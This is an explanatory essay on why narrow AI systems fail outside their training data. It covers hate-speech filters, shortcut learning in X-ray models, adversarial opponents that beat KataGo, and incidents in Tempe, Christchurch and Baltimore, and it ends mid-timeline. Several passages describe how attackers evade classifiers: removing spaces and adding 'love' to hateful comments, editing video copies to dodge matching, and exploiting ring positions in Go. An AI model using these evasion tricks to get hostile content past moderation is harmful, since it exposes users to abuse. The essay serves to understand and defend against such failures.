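# Brittle AI systems and the harm they cause, from hate-speech filters to hiring tools

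## How a narrow AI system learns to judge, and how its errors are counted

A narrow AI system is one that an organisation uses for a single task, whatever type of model it runs on. A website might use one to score comments for abuse and decide which to hide, and an employer might use one to rank job applications and decide whom to interview. Many of these systems do well on material like their training data and badly on anything else. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) removed the spaces between words in hateful comments and added the word "love", and most of the hate-speech detectors they tested stopped flagging the comments. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon's experimental résumé scorer, which gave job candidates between one and five stars, marked down women.

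### From labelled examples to a verdict

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one, developers usually collect examples, have people label them, and use an algorithm to find the patterns that go with each label. The labelled examples are called training data. One collection that Gröndahl and colleagues used holds about 116,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. Ten crowd workers judged each comment, and 13,590 were labelled "personal attack". Another collection came from searching Twitter for known hate-speech phrases. Three workers then labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neither.

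OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has no access to the written policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common and how they differ from the rest.

The algorithm works on numbers, so the developer first turns each text into features, which are properties a program can measure. The features can be the words and short runs of words in the text. A word that never occurred in the training data has no feature of its own, and many detectors replace it with one all-purpose marker for unknown words. The features can also be sequences of characters. "Stupid" contains the three-letter sequences *stu*, *tup*, *upi* and *pid*. The misspelling "stuupid" is new as a word, but it still contains three of these four sequences. Neural networks mostly represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that training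 adjusts until words used in similar ways have similar lists.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes its score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where each x records whether or how often a feature occurs, each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. The formula squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until hateful examples score high and harmless ones low. A slur gets a positive weight. A word like "love", which is rare in hateful comments, tends to get a negative one, and so lowers the score of whatever comment contains it. Neural networks combine features in more elaborate ways, but for the detectors of 2018 this mattered less than one might expect: Gröndahl and colleagues found that simple and elaborate designs did about equally well when they learned from the same data.

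To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. An employer who interviews only applicants with four stars or more is applying a threshold. Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The Coral Project's plugin for news sites rejects any comment that Perspective scores above 0.8, unless the site changes that setting. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

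A large language model can do the same job without being trained for the task. The operator writes down what counts as hate speech, adds the comment, and asks for a yes or a no. If the operator needs a score, they can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, as *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) does. Changing the policy then means editing a text instead of relabelling thousands of examples. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own models that apply a written policy, and that these models are slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries.

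An instructed model also may not apply the definition it is given. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested a range of such models with and without each dataset's definition of hate speech. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but agreement with the human labels improved significantly in only 29% of the comparisons and worsened in as many.

### Counting the errors

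A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless comment and a false negative when it misses a hateful one. Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, 1% of them hateful, and its detector catches 90% of the hateful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 (true negatives) | 99,000 |

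Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (900 + 97,020) / 100,000, or 97.9%. A program that never flags anything would score higher, at 99%. Google's machine-learning course uses the same case to warn against using accuracy when one category is rare.

Recall is the share of hateful comments that the detector catches, here 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, here 900 / (900 + 1,980), or 31%. More than two in three people whose comments this detector flags have done nothing wrong. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower one when they are far apart. Here it is 0.46.

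Precision depends heavily on how common hate speech is. If 30% of the comments were hateful, the same detector would flag 27,000 hateful comments and 1,400 harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. Research datasets often have a similar share of hateful posts. In the test portion of HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, 31% of the posts are hateful. Hate speech is much rarer in real traffic. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, the imaginary detector's precision would be below 12%.

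### What moving the threshold can do

An operator who wants fewer false positives can raise the threshold. The table continues the example with invented but plausible figures for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Hateful comments caught | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 970 | 30 | 7,920 | 11% | 0.20 |
| As before | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% | 0.46 |
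| Higher | 600 | 400 | 297 | 67% | 0.63 |

Raising the threshold keeps about 1,700 harmless comments from being flagged but lets 300 more hateful ones through. It also raises F1, but that doesn't make it the right choice, because F1 doesn't measure how much each kind of mistake harms the people affected. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against defaulting to 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or one category is rare.

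Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. If a harmless joke scores 0.9 and a veiled threat scores 0.6, any threshold low enough to catch the threat also flags the joke. Catching only the threat would require a different classifier that scores the threat higher than the joke.

Researchers measure the ordering by itself with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Girón and colleagues prefer AUC for comparing detectors across datasets, arguing that an operator can reset a threshold with a little new data.

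In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues found no score threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of eight languages. GPT-5.1, which they asked for a plain verdict, reached high recall only with very low precision. But about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so a platform could still use the scores to decide what its human reviewers read first.

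### Why a good test result may not carry over

Developers measure these quantities on a held-out test set, a part of the labelled collection used only for measurement, because a classifier could do well on its training data by memorising it. One of the datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used contains many slightly edited copies of the same texts, so they had to delete 14.7% of its training examples to keep other versions of the test texts out of training.

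A clean held-out set measures only how well the classifier does on more material from the same source. The test comments come from the same searches and labellers as the training comments, so they share any accidental patterns in the collection. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their pictures, the moons are smaller and the two shapes tend to appear in different places. A network could pass a test on similar pictures by using shape, the number of white pixels or position, and this one learned position. A shortcut is a pattern of this kind, which predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Exposing it requires pictures in which the pattern no longer holds.

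Gröndahl and colleagues found a shortcut of this sort in a real detector. It correctly passed 89% of a set of offensive but not hateful tweets, far more than its competitors. But over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its small vocabulary, and it had learned to associate the marker for unknown words with harmless text.

An obvious way to check a detector is to test it on someone else's data. Gröndahl and colleagues trained a character-based detector on the Wikipedia comments, where it reached an F1 of 0.86 (averaged over the hateful and harmless classes). The same detector scored between 0.24 and 0.50 on three Twitter collections. Retraining the same design on each of those collections raised its score to between 0.63 and 0.85, so the design did not cause the drop. Eight years later, Paschalides and colleagues still saw trained classifiers lose up to 0.54 in F1 when they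 moved to another dataset.

Larger models can have this problem too. Girón and colleagues trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on HateXplain and got an AUC of 0.92 on HateXplain's own test set. On HateCheck, a suite of constructed cases that include threats, negation and replies condemning hate, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. A version of the same model trained on a broader collection, Measuring Hate Speech, scored 0.91 on that collection's test set and 0.97 on HateCheck. The two versions scored almost the same on their own test sets, so those scores could not have predicted which would do better on HateCheck.

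Such drops can partly reflect differences in what datasets count as hateful, since a detector can lose points by correctly applying the standard it learned in training. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol each dataset's definition of hate speech but no training examples. It reached an F1 of 0.98 on HateCheck but only 0.68 on Measuring Hate Speech. Because the model had not been trained on one dataset and then tested on another, disagreement over the labels probably explains part of that gap.

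### Brittleness, ordinary error and noise

Brittleness is the tendency of a system that does well on familiar inputs to fail sharply on an unfamiliar case or after a change that should not matter. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any loss of performance when inputs depart from the training data, including when only the proportions of the categories change. That last case is better treated separately, because when hate speech becomes rarer, a detector's precision falls even though it treats each comment exactly as before.

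A system shows brittleness when its verdict on a comment flips because somebody added a space. Mistakes alone don't make a system brittle. The imaginary detector above misses 100 hateful comments in 1,000, but these are ordinary errors if the comments are sarcastic or ambiguous ones that human readers also disagree about.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turn this distinction into a measurement. They put each test question to a language model in many versions with the same meaning, with typos, extra spaces or a paraphrase, and record whether each answer is right (1) or wrong (0). The variance of these results splits into two parts:

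total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Variance between questions reflects their difficulty, while variance between versions of the same question reflects sensitivity to wording. Two models could each get half of all answers right in different ways. The first might answer half of the questions correctly in every version and the rest in none, while the second answers every question correctly in half of its versions. Their accuracy is identical, but the within-question share of the variance is zero for the first model and 100% for the second. Romanou and colleagues put that share at roughly half for most of the freely downloadable models they tested and at more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025. The most damaging changes to individual words lowered accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points for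 GPT-5 and 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Part of this may be noise. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Repeating the unchanged question would show how often the answer changes by chance. A trained logistic regression classifier does not have this problem, because it gives the same text the same score every time.

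Chance also affects measured recall when a test set contains few hateful posts. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, labelled 20,000 tweets from Kenya and found only 31 hateful ones, so catching or missing a single one changes a detector's measured recall there by about three percentage points.

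## What it means to say that a system does not understand

Adding the word "love" to a hateful comment can get it past a filter. People might then say that the filter does not understand the comment, which can mean several things. The filter may have no model of the people and events the comment describes. It may process the words without grasping what the writer meant by them. Or its decision may depend on the wrong features of the text. Each claim needs its own test, and some of these tests are much more practical than others.

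### Having a model of the things described

Researchers complained about missing models long before machine learning dominated AI. Expert systems are programs meant to capture a specialist's knowledge, often as a set of rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually did not recognise their own limits.

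McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. Its rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, laboratory tests and antibiotics, but nothing in the program represented illness or death. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over.

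The cholera case suggests that we can test whether a system has a model by asking it about consequences that nobody wrote into it. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) argue in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean mental models that include causes. Such models let people predict what will happen, imagine what would have happened otherwise, and explain both.

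Board games allow a precise version of this test because their rules define which moves are legal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attacker that plays against a model trained to continue sequences of moves. On each turn, the attacker chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. A model that keeps track of the board should not make illegal moves, however strange the position. No such rules exist for insults or careers, so hate-speech filters and résumé scorers are much harder to test this way.

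### Grasping meaning as opposed to form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to achieve by speaking. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which expression e can serve intent i. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

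A system that learns only by predicting text is trained on expressions without the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between the two, however much text it gets. They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns from statistical patterns how one of them tends to reply, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give useful advice because it has never learned what objects the word "stick" refers to.

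A test for meaning would therefore require a system to connect words to things, for example by pointing to the part of a photograph that someone has just called cute. Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear emergency as a prompt, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained on form alone, so today's chatbots do not refute it by giving sensible advice about bears. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from datasets in which people have marked how pieces of text relate. Current chatbots also learn from images and human feedback, so the argument no longer covers them. It arguably never covered hate-speech filters, since each label in their training data records how a reader interpreted a comment.

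Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Those who see understanding in language models point to how well the models perform. Sceptics answer that a large enough store of correlations could produce the same performance. If the sceptics are right, no test of performance can settle whether a model understands language.

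### Responding to what matters

Someone who has to decide whether to use a filter can ask a more modest question: do its verdicts change when they should, and stay the same when they should not? Write f(x) for the system's verdict on an input x. Let s be a change that leaves the correct answer as it was, and c a change that reverses it. A system that understands its task, in this sense, satisfies

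f(s(x)) = f(x) and f(c(x)) ≠ f(x)

for nearly all the inputs and changes that it will meet. Take the comment "I will hurt you". Misspelling "hurt" should not alter the verdict, while inserting "never" before it should. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that flags everything meets the first one perfectly.

This sense of understanding is the most useful one for judging narrow systems because testers can apply it without a theory of minds or access to the system's inner workings. They can count how often each condition fails, testing filters on pairs of hateful and harmless sentences and résumé screeners on pairs of candidates in which one is clearly better qualified. Understanding in this sense is also a matter of degree, so a system can understand threats well and sarcasm badly.

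The definition has several limits. A gigantic table of stored answers could satisfy it without having a model of anything. It also does not address experience, which Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate with the word "tickle". A language model can use the word correctly but has never felt a tickle. People also have to decide which changes matter, and they may disagree about whether a joke is still a joke when a different person tells it. Finally, a good result covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to test.

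### How a system learns a shortcut

Shortcuts are a common reason systems fail this kind of test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* explains them by starting with every rule a network could learn and narrowing the set. Training removes rules that give wrong answers on the training data, and a held-out test exposes those that merely memorise it. The remaining rules, including shortcuts, all look equally good.

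The network that told stars from moons by their position did no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around.

Which rule a network learns depends partly on how it is built and on its training objective. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way. Once a network has found one simple feature that works, the most common objective for classifiers does little to make it learn others. A network that can recognise cows by the grass around them may therefore learn little about cows themselves and fail on a picture of a cow on a beach.

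Language models have taken similar shortcuts. In one benchmark, a model read an argument, such as that people convicted of felonies should be allowed to vote, and had to choose which of two statements was consistent with it. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human performance. Mitchell and Krakauer recount that researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the dataset so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance.

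### The X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that these networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. The networks' developers had taken the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other people from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs.

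To find out, DeGrave and colleagues built networks in the same way. Their positive examples came from a public collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which its creators had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative examples came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

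The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, where both positive and negative images came from the same region. But networks trained on the Spanish images had the same problem in reverse, scoring high on Spanish X-rays and low on the others.

Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess complexity is unlikely to explain it. The task itself might also have changed, since X-rays printed in scientific papers are likely to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

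They then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources.

A highlighted marker might still have little influence, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps affected the positive image as strongly, and only four affected the negative one as strongly. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds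 about 700-fold.

These networks met neither condition of the definition above. A change of marker, which has no medical meaning, could outweigh the evidence from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They also warned that testing at a second hospital may not reveal every shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray will do better than chance at both without detecting any disease.

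The episode probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Equal scores, different systems

Two networks trained by the same process can get the same test score and still rely on different features. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Training starts from random numbers, so chance can decide which of these models the developer gets.

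D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary photographs, the 50 versions performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, their accuracy varied far more, with an average of 19.7% and a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

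They found the same with a shortcut based on gender. They produced 100 versions of a BERT model that rates how similar two sentences are. Then they checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. The correlation between the answers and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. All 100 versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, so a developer who looked only at that score could not have known how strongly their model relied on the shortcut.

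Underspecification calls for a different remedy from a shortcut that raises the test score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried information about the surgeon's judgement that the rest of the image might not contain, so ignoring them would have lowered the score. Any accurate model trained on those images would probably use the ink, so the developer has to change the data. In the stars and moons example, a network that used shape would have scored as well as one that used position. The developer could therefore train several versions and keep one that passes a further test, if they know what to test for.

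### Go programs, people and mathematics

The systems discussed so far were all mediocre at their tasks once the shortcut was gone. Go programs are a harder case, because they play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but the opponent itself played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

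The opponent lured KataGo into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones was open to capture. KataGo did not protect the ring in time and lost it all at once. More thinking time helped only somewhat. When KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move, the opponent still won 72% of the games. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

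Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each one:

- KataGo's developer had added positions with such rings to its training games. The resulting program held up well against the original opponent, but a new one with a larger ring won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
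- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh opponent then won 81% of its games at a moderate search depth, after less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and it also lost to ring attacks.

KataGo's understanding of Go is excellent in most of the game but poor in positions with rings of stones. In nearly every position that arises between strong players, its moves respond to what matters better than a human champion's do. They do not when there are rings, although an amateur can easily learn how to defend them. KataGo's average playing strength did not reveal this weakness.

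People take shortcuts too. A student who memorises a chapter can do better on a multiple-choice test than one who has thought about the subject, but then be unable to answer an essay question. People also recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, although *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* notes that removing those surroundings affects people's answers much less than a network's. Using a shortcut therefore does not prove a lack of understanding, which is better judged by how much performance drops when the shortcut no longer works.

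One system's failure also reveals little about AI in general. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. It would be a mistake to doubt the abilities of the system that found this proof because a stray space can defeat a hate-speech filter, or to trust the filter because of the proof.

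### Missing understanding or missing data

A critic could accept all of these cases and still think that "understanding" is the wrong word. The network that sorted stars from moons by position was trained on pictures that fitted both that rule and the correct one, so nothing in its training ruled out position. On this view, systems learn what their data supports, and each failure only exposes examples that the developers left out. Saying that the system "does not understand" would then add nothing to the explanation and make an ordinary engineering problem sound deep.

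Some evidence fits this view well. The language model that had barely beaten chance on HateCheck did very well on it after researchers trained it on a broader collection of data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that a popular COVID-19 X-ray dataset contained shortcuts based on image sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* argued that rings had been too rare in KataGo's practice games for it to learn a general way of handling them. After its developer started a few tenths of a percent of the games from positions with rings, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions changed greatly within two months.

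The view is strongest if it means that the right examples would fix the problem, and weaker if it means only that systems need more data. If cows stand on grass in a thousand photographs, they will probably stand on grass in most of a million. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes the same point about X-rays, where additional images do not necessarily help but less biased and more accurately labelled ones can.

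That can be true of a system that does not understand its task in the sense defined above, since it may respond to the wrong things because examples were missing. The disagreement is about whether fixing some failures also fixes similar ones. Suppose engineers find twenty variants of a failure, add ten to the training data and keep the other ten for testing. If the system lacked only a few examples, it should make fewer errors on all twenty. If it learns each variant separately, it should improve mainly on the ten it trained on, and an attacker can keep finding new ones. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the same distinction for KataGo, between one or two bugs that extra training could fix and a huge supply of errors that never runs out.

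The nine rounds of attack and defence by Tseng and colleagues come close to this experiment. In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker, usually in more than 95% of games. The next attacker then won with a ring of a slightly different shape or in a different place. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had learned something narrower than what a person learns from one explanation. Some of it carried over, since the final version was harder to attack than the original at deep search settings.

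This counts against the idea that a modest number of extra examples would have been enough, but it does not rule out that many more would have been. Defenders of the data view would have to say in advance how many examples they need, because they can never be proved wrong if they can always ask for more. The HateCheck result supports their view more, because the model improved on test sentences from a source it had not trained on.

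## Inputs the system was not prepared for

Rings of stones may have defeated KataGo because they had rarely come up in its practice games. Attackers searched for that gap, but narrow systems also receive unfamiliar inputs when nobody is trying to fool them, such as a closed lane, images from a hospital's new scanner, or a teenager holding a bag of crisps at an odd angle.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

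A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Write x for an input, y for its correct label and P(x, y) for how often the two occur together. There is a shift whenever

P_training(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

New kinds of input may appear, such as a slur that people coined after the developers collected the training comments. An outlier is an input of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data.

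Familiar inputs may also come in new proportions. During an election, a filter might receive five times as many political comments as usual. It treats each comment as before, but if it is less accurate on political comments than on others, it makes more mistakes overall.

Finally, the meaning of a label can change. If a platform decides that a certain insult now counts as hate speech, existing comments that contain it need a new label. The filter cannot detect this change from the comments, because their text is the same as before. Differing definitions probably also partly explain why detectors fail on one another's datasets.

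The remedy also depends on what changed. New kinds of input call for new examples, and changed definitions call for new labels. If only the proportions of harmful and harmless cases have changed, moving the threshold may be enough.

### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a system errs on 1% of ordinary inputs, which make up 95% of the total, and on 30% of an unusual kind that makes up the other 5%. Its average error is

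0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

If the unusual kind grows to 20% of inputs, the average becomes

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%

The error has almost tripled, although the system has not changed. Someone who watched only the average might look for a software bug that does not exist.

The average is also a poor guide to what developers should fix. If they halve the error on ordinary inputs, the first average falls from 2.45% to just under 2%, which looks like progress, but people with unusual inputs still face an error rate of 30%. If the test set contains no unusual inputs, the measured error is 1% and the test does not reveal the problem.

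### Rare, impossible and hostile inputs

A rare input has a correct answer that the system should give. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so a self-driving car has to handle them even if they make up a tiny share of its sensor data.

Other inputs have no correct answer among the options. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs cannot correctly label an aeroplane, and a résumé scorer cannot sensibly rate a blank page. Such inputs still arrive because cameras fail and people upload the wrong file. The system should reject them instead of giving them a label or score.

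A hostile input is one that somebody chose because it causes a failure. Average error rates are a poor measure of this danger, because the attacker decides how often the input occurs. In the example above, an attacker who discovers the unusual kind of input can send only that kind, which raises the error rate to 30%. A failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a million attempts can happen every time an attacker tries.

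### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

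| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
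| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Pedestrian never appears in the table. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The changing labels also made it harder for the software to predict Herzberg's movement. The software normally combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for its category, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the past positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

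The car had enough time to stop. It was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 45 mph. By a simple calculation, it needed roughly 140 feet to stop within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the end of that second, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to reduce the force of a collision. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg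 at 39 mph.

The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor oversight of operators. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of self-driving car tests. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it.

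The crash therefore had causes beyond a classifier failing on an outlier. A better classifier might have recognised Herzberg, but a simpler rule might also have saved her: keep track of where an object has been, however it is classified. After the crash, Uber adopted that rule and allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permitted even when it could not avoid a collision.

### The Christchurch video

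On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook used AI to find live videos that might show suicide or other harm, so that its reviewers could check them quickly and contact emergency services. The system did not flag the video of the attack.

A few days later, Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, gave the company's explanation in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). He wrote that such a system needs many thousands of examples of each kind of content. Facebook had enough examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda, but few videos of this kind existed. A system that flagged more videos might also have flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, which can look similar, and reviewers could then have missed the real attack among them.

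Users did not alert Facebook in time either. Fewer than 200 people watched the video live, and none reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the 17-minute broadcast ended. Facebook reviewed reports about recently ended broadcasts faster only if the user reported a suicide risk, and this user had chosen another reason. The company removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views.

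By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy elsewhere. In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 more that had already gone online, roughly a fifth of all the copies it caught that day.

Facebook looked for copies by comparing new uploads with the known video, which did not require the thousands of examples needed to recognise an attack. But users had filmed their screens, cut the video or recorded it in other formats, and some had edited it deliberately to avoid a match. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It caught some of them by comparing the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture had changed.

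The original broadcast was a rare input, while the copies included both hostile and accidental variations. Nothing in Facebook's account shows that an alert would have reached the police in time to prevent the deaths in the mosques, so it would be wrong to blame the filter for them. The missed detection harmed those who saw the video and the families of the people in it. Fortune (2019) reported sharp criticism of Facebook for letting the video spread. Rosen's account, which is also the company's defence, explains why the AI had little to learn from, but not why the rule for urgent reports covered only suicide.

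### The gun alert in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a program that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of Doritos and put it in his pocket before police officers arrived and pointed their guns at him.

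The alert had passed one human check and failed another. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it to the school system. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence that followed:

- At 7:04 p.m., the alert went out for review.
- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had examined it and cancelled it.
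- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

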